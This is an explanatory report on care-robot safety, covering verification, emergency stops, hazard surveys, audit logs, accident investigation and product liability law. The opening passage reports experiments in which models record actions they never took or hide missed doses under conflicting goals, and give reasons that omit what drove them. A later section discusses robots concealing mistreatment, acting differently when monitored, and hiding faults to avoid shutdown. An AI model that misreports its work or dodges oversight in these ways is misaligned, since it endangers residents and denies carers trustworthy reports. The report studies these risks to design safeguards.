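The experiments give care providers a reason to word a robot's goals carefully. A manager who tells a robot to finish the morning round whatever happens creates the same kind of conflict as the researchers did, and the model might then record a wash that never took place. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because they used invented situations, mostly about office work or computing. Summerfield and colleagues stress the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do, so a model that hides a missed dose when a tester tells it to may never do so on an ordinary ward.

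Asking the robot for its reasons may not help much either. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answer to a question, but the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. So if the robot's log for that Tuesday evening reads "She was asleep, so I let her rest", this might be the real reason, part of it, or only a plausible explanation.

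## Which safeguards work against which source?

The woman with cancer whose robot gave no reminder on Tuesday needed a different safeguard for each possible cause, and each safeguard would have done little about the other causes. Testing the robot through a clock change would probably have caught the bug. A summary screen ("No reminder on Tuesdays. Is that right?") might have alerted the carer to the unticked box. A copy of the schedule stored in the robot would have let it give the reminder without a connection, and a PIN would have made things harder for the thief.

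### Testing and proving the software

Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, and watching what happens. It can use the real software and real people, but it covers only the situations that somebody tries. If a robot's decisions depend on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the fridge is open, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Trying them all at one test per second would take 34 years.

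Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive search to check that a rule always holds. In model checking, one form of formal verification, engineers write a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, and a program searches every state the model can reach. If the rule can fail in the model, the program can show a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, applied model checking to the Care-O-bot in the University of Hertfordshire's robot house. The robot's high-level decisions came from 31 default rules of the form "if the tray is raised and empty, lower it". The team translated these rules into a model, added a simulated resident and checked four requirements:

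- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If she sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet offered to watch with her, it eventually comes and offers.
- Once it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that her medicine is due.

At first, the simulated resident simply did one of six things each hour between noon and 9 p.m., such as watching television or doing nothing. The team then made her more realistic, using sensor records of a person who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. The table shows how much work the medicine requirement took.

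| Simulated resident | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 | 10 seconds |
| Replay of 21 hours from the sensor records | 51,009 | 4 seconds |
| 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 1.7 minutes |
| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,430,294 | 14 minutes |

The program found no errors with any of the four simulated residents. This proof is more thorough than any series of tests in a real house could be, but it covers only the model. Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor was accurate, so the model contained no unlit rooms or missed detections. They also describe the four requirements as a small subset of what the robot has to do.

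The wording of a requirement matters too. The medicine requirement is that the robot will eventually register that the medicine is due, which doesn't guarantee that the woman hears a reminder or takes the tablet. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a robot that registered the 5 p.m. dose at 8:30 would pass.

*The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, reports less reassuring results from a different model of the same 31 rules. This model included the priorities that decide which behaviour the robot carries out when several are possible. Answering the doorbell had a priority of 70, warning about an open fridge 60, and the 5 p.m. medicine behaviours 50. In the model, the doorbell could ring at any moment, and an urgent behaviour could interrupt some less urgent ones.

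Dixon and colleagues checked seven requirements, and as they had expected, three held and four failed. One failed because the robot may be busy with the doorbell and not report an open fridge. Dixon and colleagues also couldn't prove any of the requirements that had held in an early version of Webster's study. In that version, the doorbell never rang and nothing interrupted the robot.

A failed requirement isn't always dangerous. If the woman closes the fridge while the robot is at the front door, the robot never gives its warning, but nobody needs it any more. The robot's priorities are still worth reviewing, because they also allow an open fridge to cut off a medicine reminder. A model checker can reveal this, but a person has to decide which task should come first.

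Carers can also add behaviours. Menon and Holthaus point out that a maker therefore can't know all of a robot's safety-critical behaviours when it goes into use. A proof about 31 rules doesn't cover a 32nd rule that a carer adds, so the robot would need a new check after every change.

Translating a robot's program into a model can also introduce mistakes. Dixon and colleagues translated the rules by hand, which they acknowledge is error-prone. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that automates the translation for behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of a robot's choices. Engineers can check the resulting model and then run it on the robot. This makes the model match the program more closely, but it doesn't make the model a more accurate description of the house. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020)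 notes that most formal verification in robotics has concentrated on the robot's internal structure, so the person is often the least well-modelled part.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) combines three methods to check a robot that hands objects to a co-worker: model checking, a simulation that ran the robot's real code, and experiments with the robot itself. Model checking covered the most possibilities with the least realism, and the experiments did the opposite. When the results disagreed, the team corrected mistakes in the models and requirements until the results matched. This is a good way to find modelling errors, but all the methods could still rely on the same false assumption, for instance that the person's hand is steady.

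Exhaustive search was practical for the Care-O-bot because its decisions came from a short list of rules. A language model that accepts any sentence has no such list, but makers of a robot that uses one could still apply model checking to a simpler program that blocks dangerous commands, such as starting a lift before the strap is fastened.

### Safety functions that don't depend on the plan

Some safeguards work even if the robot's decision is wrong. According to Menon and Holthaus, the Care-O-bot 4 has three laser scanners around its base that detect obstacles in every direction at ankle height and are connected to a dedicated safety controller. Two safe-torque-off switches, one at the base and one at the torso, can stop the motors from producing any force. Either the scanners or a person can trigger these switches. A person does so by pressing an emergency button on the robot's front or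 back or by using a wireless stop.

These functions help against several sources of harm. If the robot is about to drive into someone's leg, the scanners should stop it whether the cause is a bug, a wrong instruction or a malicious operator. But they only detect objects at ankle height, so they could miss the head of a man bending down to pick up his glasses. They also don't protect a hand at the unguarded arm joint, so someone still has to watch the arms, and they can't prevent the robot from giving someone the wrong tablet.

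### What ISO 13482 requires

Under ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, makers should first try to remove a hazard through the design, then guard against whatever danger remains, and finally tell users about any remaining risk. If an arm joint can crush fingers, a maker might first reshape it so that no finger fits into the gap. If that isn't possible, it could add a sensor that stops the arm. A warning in the manual comes last because it works only if people read and remember it. By the same logic, having someone watch the Care-O-bot's arm is a fairly weak safeguard, since it depends on that person's attention.

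ISO's 2024 draft revision applies the same order to most hazards and adds a step for checking that the measures work. Its sections include mental stress, autonomous decisions, environmental conditions, power failure and unauthorised use. To decide how reliable a safety function must be, makers consider how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. Someone who can't get out of bed has little chance of avoiding a moving robot arm, so a robot for that person should need more reliable safety functions than one for active adults.

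The 2014 edition still applied in June 2026 because ISO had not yet approved the revision. Work on the revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The new edition will cover service robots in general but exclude medical and industrial uses.

The standard is probably more useful for preventing crushed fingers than missed reminders. None of the draft's section headings mention missed alarms or people relying too much on the robot, though the section on autonomous decisions may cover some of these cases.

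### When stopping does harm

In a factory, an emergency stop usually makes things safer because the workers can walk away, but a care robot may be holding somebody up. Suppose a sensor fails while a robot is helping a woman out of a chair. If she is only 5 cm above the seat, the robot should probably lower her again. If she is almost upright, it may be safer to finish the lift so that she can hold on to her walking frame. Halfway up, the robot might have to hold her still and call a carer. The designers have to specify a response for each stage, or they leave a specification gap for failures that happen during a lift.

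Cutting the force from the motors can also be the wrong way to stop a robot. It works well for a wheeled base on a level floor, but a raised arm holding a person would sink under their weight if it had no brakes. With brakes, the arm stays up, but the carer needs a way to lower it by hand if the power is off. Stopping is also a problem, though a smaller one, for a robot carrying a tray of tea. Menon and Holthaus warn that a failure could leave the arm stuck in an unpredictable position and spill hot liquid on someone.

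Stopping can also separate a robot from the person who needs it. In a scenario imagined by Salvini and colleagues, a humanoid robot carries a wheelchair user's luggage through an airport. Teenagers surround the robot, and it stops to avoid hurting them. It loses contact with the wheelchair, and the pair miss their flight. Such a stop could be dangerous if the robot were carrying the user's oxygen.

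Alternatively, a robot can keep operating with reduced abilities. *Expect the Unexpected* suggests that a robot that can no longer detect obstacles could ask its user to lead it by the hand while it displays a signal warning others to keep away. That may be better than leaving an 85-year-old user stranded in a shopping mall, but it would be a poor plan if the robot weighs 100 kg and the user is unsteady on her feet.

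For a robot that watches over someone, stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do, because nobody may notice. A robot that has crashed completely can't report the failure, but a separate device can solve much of this problem. For example, the robot could send a "still working" signal to the nurses' station every minute, and an alarm there could sound if three in a row are missed. Staff would then learn of a crash within about three minutes instead of the next morning.

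The signal needs to come from the fall detector itself, because a signal from the robot's main program may continue after the detector has crashed. A poor network connection would also cause false alarms, so someone again has to choose a threshold, in this case how much signal loss triggers an alarm.

### Surveying the surroundings

Engineers usually start a hazard analysis with the robot's job. For a robot that carries drinks, they might ask what happens if it drops the cup or goes to the wrong room. But a robot in a home also encounters many things unrelated to drinks. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) calls these encounters non-mission interactions and argues that they may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to handle. Its method, now known as Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, uses sets of prompt words to help people find the hazards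 in these interactions early. *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems* (Caleb-Solly and Harper) likewise describes the method as a way to find hazards that the design specification doesn't mention.

A survey of this kind for the drinks robot might go as follows:

1. Write down the robot's job and its route, say from the kitchen to room 6.
2. Walk the route at different times of day and list everything the robot could meet, including surfaces, objects, animals and people.
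3. Go through the prompt words for each item. What if the robot doesn't detect it, mistakes it for something else or touches it? What if it moves suddenly?
4. Follow each answer through to a possible injury, and estimate how likely and how serious it would be.
5. Choose a measure and decide who is responsible for it.
6. Repeat the survey when the building, the residents or the robot's job changes.

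The table gives some invented results.

| What the robot meets | Prompt | Possible harm | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oxygen tube on the floor | Not detected | A wheel pulls the tube off a man's face | Fix the tube along the wall |
| A freshly mopped corridor | Surface changes | The wheels slip and the tea spills | Cleaners pause the robot while the floor dries |
| A woman asleep with her legs stretched out | Mistaken for furniture | The robot passes too close and hits her foot | Require a wider gap around chairs |
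| A cat | Moves suddenly | The robot brakes hard and spills the tea | Put a lid on the cup |

The best safeguards may be very simple. For example, a lid on a container reduces the harm from a spill whether the robot braked for a cat, slipped on a wet floor or had a software fault.

A survey can only list hazards that people notice or imagine. Hazards are also much easier to examine one at a time than in combination. Thirty hazards make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, far more than anyone will discuss in a meeting. A survey that considered each hazard separately might not have predicted the midnight incident in Milan, which required three conditions at once.

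The evidence for the method is also limited. Dogramadzi and colleagues applied it in several small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. Such trials can show that engineers can use the method and that it produces a list of hazards, but not that robots hurt fewer people after a survey.

### Training, limits and clear reports

Training is the obvious response to operator error, and Salvini and colleagues call for rules that require users to be trained. In 2021, they knew of no effort to teach lay users about the dangers of mobile robots. Training should help most with mistakes in James Reason's sense. For example, the carer who thought the robot would notice a fall on its rounds needed to know that it couldn't.

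Training would do much less for the carer who touched the wrong room number or forgot to switch the alert back on, because she already knew what to do. A course on lifting also wouldn't help a carer who works alone on a night when the rules require two people for a lift, because she needs a colleague to lift with her.

Limits on settings can reduce the harm from these slips and lapses. Suppose carers pause a bed alert four times a night, or 1,460 times a year, and forget to turn it back on once in every 100 pauses. The resident would then be without an alert on about 15 nights a year, possibly until morning. If each pause ended automatically after 15 minutes, carers would forget just as often, but each lapse would leave the resident without an alert for only a few minutes.

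A limit can also catch a wrong dose. The robot could refuse to save a daily reminder for a weekly drug such as methotrexate until a second nurse has confirmed it. But this check would not catch a reminder for the right drug at a plausible but wrong time. A strict limit can also interfere with a doctor's unusual but correct prescription. If that happens often, staff will probably bypass the limit, for example by entering the drug under another name, and it will no longer protect patients.

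Clear reports help when something has already gone wrong. A carer learns almost nothing from "Error 47", so the robot should say what has stopped working and what to do instead, for example "I can't detect falls in room 12. Please check on her every half hour." It should send this message to staff as well as the resident, particularly if the resident has dementia. *Expect the Unexpected* also suggests that the robot could ask its user simple questions to narrow down the cause, or report the problem to an engineer who can run tests remotely.

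Companies may not like such openness. *Expect the Unexpected* says they seem to care more about looking perfect than about sharing information, and it is hard to find out how their robots fail. It also cites research in which warning people about a robot's imperfections improved their opinion of the robot and its service after a failure, so openness might hurt companies less than they fear.

But people may follow a robot even after a warning, as some did in the evacuation experiment. So if a robot detects that its directions are unreliable, it should both report the fault and stop giving directions.

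### Reports, audits and deterrents against deliberate mistreatment

The measures so far are meant for cases where everyone involved wants the robot to work properly. Cooney and colleagues propose others for a robot that deliberately mistreats someone and perhaps hides it, but they describe these in about a page and don't test them. Their causal network for dementia care is meant for honest mistakes.

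One proposed safeguard is for care robots to record their interactions in a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter without being noticed. Each block of entries contains a short code calculated from the previous block, and several parties keep copies. If someone changes Tuesday's entry from "no reminder" to "reminder given", the code in the next block no longer matches, and the altered copy differs from the others.

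A blockchain protects an entry from later changes but doesn't make it true. It would preserve the false "reminder done" entry that the clock bug left. Recording everything would also produce a huge amount of data. Cooney and colleagues suggest summaries, but admit that these could leave out important events. Privacy is another problem, because a resident may not want several organisations to keep a permanent record of her trips to the toilet.

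The record can still help with accidental faults. Cooney and colleagues say that even without a blockchain, robots should store their reports so that they survive a technical glitch. The Hobbit team lost data when its logging stopped without warning. A separate copy and an alert when new entries stopped arriving would have reduced that loss. For most care homes, a daily copy on someone else's computer would probably provide much of the benefit at far less cost.

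The scheme also needs enough honest participants. It aims for Byzantine fault tolerance, which means that a system keeps working even if some members fail or give false information. In the best-known version, more than two-thirds of the members must be reliable. If the maker, the care home, the family and an inspector each keep a copy, the system can cope with one liar but not with two who work together. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if all parties deceive deliberately, for example if carers, the sensors in the home or even the person with dementia collude with the robot. The threshold is also optimistic for care, because the family and the inspector usually weren't in the room and can agree on what the robot recorded without knowing whether it happened.

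Independent audits deal with this better because their evidence doesn't come from the robot. Cooney and colleagues propose that separate systems should occasionally monitor the robot's interactions, and that sensors in the home could immediately show if someone is injured or cold. A temperature sensor detects a cold room whether the robot left the window open out of malice, because of a bug or because a carer told it to. Audits therefore work about equally well against deliberate and honest failures, unless the robot or a person behaves better while being monitored.

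Occasional audits are much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. Suppose an auditor checks a random 5% of a robot's daily reminders. If the robot skips the reminder every day, the chance of catching at least one skip within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If it skips only one reminder in that time, the chance is 5%. The audit could therefore easily miss a single missed dose of a heart drug, whatever its cause.

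Cooney and colleagues also mention using other robots to detect lies, which is much less convincing. They note that people, including professionals, are hardly better than chance at detecting lies, and the one program they cite was built to classify truth and lying in general, not to judge care robots. Comparing the robot's account with the medicine dispenser would be a better way to check whether it gave someone a tablet.

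The proposed deterrents vary widely in quality. One is to ban any algorithm that could cause harm or allow dishonesty. Taken literally, that would rule out any robot strong enough to lift a person and any language model that can produce a false sentence. Another is to tie a robot that cares about its own survival to a single person, and to destroy its software, and perhaps its hardware, when she dies. That could create new dangers, because the robot would have a reason to overrule her if she were dying and refused treatment, or to hide a fault that might get it switched off.

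Making it easier to sue or fine the company is more sensible and would also discourage honest carelessness. For example, a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test how its robots handle a clock change. But fines work slowly and do little to deter a carer who misuses a robot or a company that is about to close.

The most useful proposal in this group may be to limit how far a robot can change through learning and to require clear reports of any changes. Cooney and colleagues want to prevent a repeat of what happened to the chatbot Tay. The proposal would also help the man with dementia whose robot stopped suggesting a wash because he shouted at it every time. A nurse who read "I no longer suggest washing" in a weekly report could correct the robot before he developed sore skin.

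## How is the cause of an accident established, and who is answerable?

An accident investigator tries to find out why someone was hurt and how to stop it from happening again, while a court decides who has to pay. They need much the same evidence but can reach different answers, because an event can help to cause an accident without being anyone's fault, and the law can make a company pay even if it was careful.

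### The case of Rose

Winfield and colleagues' *Robot Accident Investigation* centres on an invented accident. Rose, who lives in a retirement complex, has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and falls, but the robot raises no alarm. A neighbour later finds her on the floor, and a paramedic notices the robot wandering between the living area and the kitchen for no apparent reason.

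The investigators learn a good deal from interviews. Rose had forgotten to put on her fall-alarm bracelet. After the fall she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. Michelle, the cleaner, had wiped the robot all over with disinfectant, as the complex required. But nobody saw the fall, Rose remembers nothing after it, the neighbour was too shocked to notice the robot, and Michelle isn't sure where it was while she cleaned. Without the robot's record, the investigators would have had to guess why it stayed silent.

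### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and colleagues want every robot to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. It records, with timestamps, what the robot sensed and said, its motor commands, battery level, network connection and main decisions.

Rose's robot has such a recorder, which covers the previous 24 hours. The robot repeatedly lost its connection to the home hub in that time, once when the fall happened. The hub is the device that links the robot to sensors around the flat. The robot's camera and other navigation sensors were also producing wrong data. The recorder has no entry for the fall, but it does show that the robot asked aloud several times for help with its connection. Rose probably didn't understand these requests.

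*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, which could destroy the evidence of an accident in a home. If the recorder holds 24 hours of data and the robot keeps running, the record of a fall on Monday afternoon is gone by Tuesday evening. A recorder could save its data whenever the robot raises an alarm, but that wouldn't help with an accident like Rose's, in which the robot never raised one.

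The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, as are the fields for motors, sensors, cameras, microphones and Wi-Fi. In the records of what the robot did, only the time and a few technical entries are compulsory, so a maker could follow the draft and store almost nothing that would have helped Rose's investigators. Some flexibility makes sense in a first draft, since robots have different sensors, but a regulator would need a stricter list of compulsory fields.

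### Asking why, one event at a time

To get from facts to causes, Winfield and colleagues use why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect witness statements, logs and physical evidence.
2. Settle the facts, and look for physical evidence to back up what witnesses remember.
3. List the relevant events, including things that should have happened but didn't.
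4. Put the accident at the top of a diagram and work downwards, asking why each event happened.
5. Check every link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If it would, the earlier event wasn't a cause of it.

Rose's case needs two diagrams, one to explain the fall, in which the robot played no part, and one to explain why there was no alarm. The robot had four ways to detect the fall, and all of them failed. It was too far away to hear her, probably because it couldn't locate her without the hub. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. Data from the sensors around the flat couldn't reach it. And Rose wasn't wearing the bracelet, which also sent its signal through the hub.

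The robot could raise an alarm only if it registered the fall and got a message out. The table shows what would probably have happened if just one thing had been different.

| The one change | Would the robot have learned of the fall? | Could it have sent a message? |
|---|---|---|
| Rose wears the bracelet | No, because the signal goes through the hub | No |
| Michelle uses no disinfectant | Perhaps | No |
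| The hub connection holds | Probably, from the sensors around the flat | Yes |
| The robot has a mobile-phone link as a backup | Probably not | Yes |

Only a working hub connection would probably have brought help, so the lost connection passes the test in step 5, while the forgotten bracelet and the disinfectant fail it. But the lost connection wasn't the whole cause. Wireless connections often fail, and this failure left the robot unable to communicate only because its designers had routed nearly everything through one hub. That design would have done no harm if the connection had held, so both the external factor and the design weakness were necessary for the harm.

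The bracelet and the disinfectant still matter for preventing the next accident. If the complex repaired only the hub, Rose might fall somewhere the flat's sensors don't cover, and whether anyone came could then depend on the bracelet. Asking whether an accident would have happened without a particular fault tends to hide that fault when another would have caused the same result. Partly for this reason, investigators often use the Swiss cheese model, based on James Reason's work, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

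Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend six changes. The first is the backup link, which on its own would probably not have helped Rose, because the robot didn't know she had fallen. It makes more sense combined with the second, that the robot should use the link to report a lost connection to an engineer instead of telling Rose.

They add that analysts can formally prove such a diagram correct. But the proof checks the reasoning and can't show that disinfectant ruined the sensors. A real investigator could test that by wiping an identical sensor every week and seeing whether it fails.

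### What the staged accidents found

The team later tested these ideas by staging accidents with volunteers. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot of April 2022, in which Rose became Ross because all the volunteers were men. A humanoid robot called Pepper wandered around while a "neighbour" found Ross on the kitchen floor. Two investigators who did not know the script examined the room, the robot's log and the statements of five people, and correctly worked out what part the robot had played.

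RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, reports the same success with a new cast in July 2022. In June 2023, investigators looked into a girl's unhealthy attachment to a toy robot dog. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, and the investigators again found out why the robot had misbehaved.

The third case best shows where a log stops being useful. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in a warehouse in February 2024. Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms, argues with his supervisor, Mike. They scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face,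 and he says that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands.

The investigators were confident that the exoskeleton in the second accident had lost power while Paul was lifting, because every reading in the log had dropped to zero. It had lost power, because the research team cut it on purpose. But zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. For safety, the team cut the power while Paul was not moving a box, so the investigators' belief that it failed in mid-lift must have come largely from Paul's account.

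They couldn't settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counts in Paul's favour, but a fault had kept the recorder from storing the signals from his muscles. The recorder also took only one reading a second. It would miss an arm movement out and back within half a second about half the time, so the log is fairly weak evidence that Paul didn't push him.

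Afterwards, the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a danger in doing so, since a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. They found the muscle and control data hard to understand and had no exoskeleton expert to help them.

These exercises show that outsiders can use a robot's log to work out what happened. They are weaker evidence that the investigators succeeded because of the log, since no second team investigated the same accident without one. The people who wrote the scripts also judged the results, and a scripted accident has a clear explanation, which a real one may not have.

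### What a log can show about intention

Even if the exoskeleton had logged every muscle signal, the log could not have shown what Paul intended, because his arm might have moved the same way whether he was pushing Mike or trying to keep his own balance. Logs are better at narrowing down the possibilities. If someone silenced a medicine reminder at 7:50, the log can show the time, the device and the account. But if the whole night shift shares one password, it can't show who was holding the tablet. It also can't show whether that person was stealing the medicine or letting a resident sleep.

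When a robot follows written rules, its log can come close to recording the real reason for an action. If the entry reads "rule 12: user asleep, reminder postponed", an engineer can look up rule 12, confirm that it applied and ask who wrote it, since any intention behind the action was that person's.

Learned systems have no numbered rules for an investigator to check. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines what an expert could find out about such a system after an accident, even with the maker's full cooperation. If the system is made of separate parts, the expert may find a list of the objects the robot had detected and check whether the injured person was on it. But if one large model turns camera images directly into movements, there may be no such list. The log then records the inputs and outputs, but a person may be unable to interpret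 the numbers in between.

The expert could try to replay the accident. If the robot stops for a child in a red jumper but not for the same child in a grey one, the colour probably mattered. For this to work, the recorder has to keep the exact input and the version of the model. Some models also carry over an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same picture can produce different movements unless that state is recorded and restored too. Replays can also help the maker, who, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, may be able to show that the same robot behaved correctly in an almost identical scene.

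Replaying the accident several times, changing one thing at a time, gives better evidence of what the robot was aiming at than any reason a language model writes into the log. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a proposed standard for transparency, notes that lawyers and expert witnesses must be able to interpret what accident investigators find.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

If a log is missing or hard to read, people tend to blame somebody who was in the room. That person is in the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier, a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash, and Elish argues that blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her study, which Winfield and colleagues cite, draws on accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and self-driving cars.

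In Rose's case this could easily happen to Michelle. The explanation that the cleaner ruined the robot's sensors is simple and probably true. But Michelle was following the complex's rules, nobody had told her that disinfectant could harm the robot, and the alarm would have failed that day even if she had never touched the robot. Rose could also be blamed for forgetting her bracelet, although it wouldn't have worked anyway.

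Operators are sometimes to blame, and the idea of a crumple zone is consistent with that. A carer who switches off an alarm to watch television has done something wrong, even if the maker designed the screen badly. But the idea is a reason to ask how much control the operator really had, and what she could have known, before deciding that the accident was her fault.

Aviation counters the tendency to blame by keeping safety investigations separate from lawsuits and discipline, so that people can speak openly. Social robots have no comparable investigation body. In England, a care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, and to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces, but Winfield and colleagues doubt that either has the expertise to investigate a robot. They suggest a team of three independent experts, in accident investigation,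 human-robot interaction and robot engineering, plus a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the robot's maker. The team needs the maker's engineer to obtain and interpret the data, but that engineer has a conflict of interest as the maker's employee.

When the paper was written, a family that wanted to know what had happened depended largely on the maker's goodwill. European Union law now gives families more help in finding out.

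### EU law from December 2026

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robot sold earlier normally stays under the 1985 directive, even if it hurts someone in 2030.

Under either directive, a maker has to pay for harm that a defective product causes, however careful the maker was. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or, under the new text, as safe as the law requires. The new directive makes several changes that matter for care robots:

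- Software is a product, whether it comes inside the robot, as a download or as an online service. The company behind a faulty speech recogniser can therefore be liable alongside the robot's maker. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
- Damage includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. A passing fright probably wouldn't count.
- Courts must consider the needs of the people for whom the product is meant. If its very purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so, which seems to fit a fall alarm well.
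- While a maker controls the software, it remains liable for defects that come from its updates or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once someone presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

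A further presumption applies to very complex products. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties proving her case after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of the two she can't fully prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose Rose lived in Lyon and bought her robot in 2027. She could claim for harm from lying on the floor for hours, but not for a hip broken in the fall, because the robot didn't make her fall. The maker would probably blame the lost connection. According to the directive's preamble, makers aren't responsible for internet services as such, but a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. The maker couldn't reduce what it owed Rose by blaming Michelle, although it might recover some of the money from the complex. A court could award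 Rose less if her own carelessness had contributed to the harm, but the maker would find that hard to argue about the bracelet, because it wouldn't have worked.

Two other laws add duties that apply before anyone is hurt. One is the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers many robots with moving parts and requires makers to account for both the danger of contact and the psychological stress that working close to a machine can cause. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour through learning, the machine must stay within its defined task and space and record data on safety-related decisions.

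The maker must keep those data for one year, but only to show a national authority that the machine complies. It is unclear whether an injured person could obtain them through a court. She has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The data may be gone before she brings a claim, so it is safer for a family to ask the maker straight away to preserve the log.

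The AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to log events automatically and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Until the relevant duties begin, a claimant can't get a presumption of defect by showing that a robot lacked the logs the Act will require.

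None of these laws deals with a care home that carelessly uses a robot with no defects. Claims over such carelessness still fall under each country's own law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made them easier to prove when AI was involved.

### The same claim in England

Rose's story mentions English regulators, so an English court would probably hear her case. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive, also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it has none of the new presumptions. Rose would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her harm, however complex its software was.

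| | EU, robot sold after 9 December 2026 | England |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplied on its own | A product | Unsettled |
| Getting the maker's records | Court order once the claim is plausible | Ordinary disclosure rules for lawsuits |
| If the maker withholds relevant evidence | The court must presume a defect | The judge may draw conclusions from it |
| Harm from a later update | Covered while the maker controls the software | Harder, because the Act looks at the time of supply |
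| Smallest property claim | No minimum | Must exceed £275 |

The difference matters less in a simple accident, such as when a robot arm snaps and cuts someone, because a judge can readily infer a defect. It matters more for something like a learned fall detector that misses one fall but works perfectly whenever an expert tests it. In 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of the English rules, partly because of such technology.

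### A robot that hits a child

One case in Fernández Llorca and colleagues involves a robot about 1.3 metres tall that helps autistic children practise social skills at a primary school. The robots adapt to each child, and a company runs them for the school. In one version, the robot fails to detect a child with darker skin and hits the child. In another, an autistic child behaves unexpectedly, and the robot responds by hitting the child. The child's glasses break in both versions.

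The robot itself can't be the defendant, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. That leaves its maker, the suppliers of its AI components, the supplier of the teaching software, the company that runs it and the school. What the family has to prove depends on whom they accuse of what:

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the family must prove besides the injury | What they need not prove |
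|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | The maker or a component supplier | The robot wasn't as safe as people may expect, and this caused the injury | That anyone was careless |
| Negligent operation | The company that runs the robot, or the school | The defendant didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | That the robot was defective |
| Intentional wrongdoing | A particular person | That person used the robot to hit the child on purpose | That the robot was defective or broke any safety rule |

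In 2022, Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that even an expert with access to the logs would find it very hard to prove a clear causal link. The expert might find that the robot's list of detected objects did not include the child, and suspect that this was why the robot moved its arm. But the maker could reply that the child had run into the arm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argued that the law should lighten the burden on victims.

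The new directive does much of that. The parents of the child with darker skin could begin with the medical report and a teacher's statement, and ask the court to order disclosure of the log and the maker's own tests. If those tests showed that the robot failed to detect 1 in 1,000 children with lighter skin and 1 in 50 with darker skin (invented figures), that would be strong evidence of a defect. The court would presume that the defect caused the injury, since hitting people is a typical result of not detecting them. The parents might not need the figures, because a classroom robot that hits a child during an ordinary lesson may well count as an obvious malfunction.

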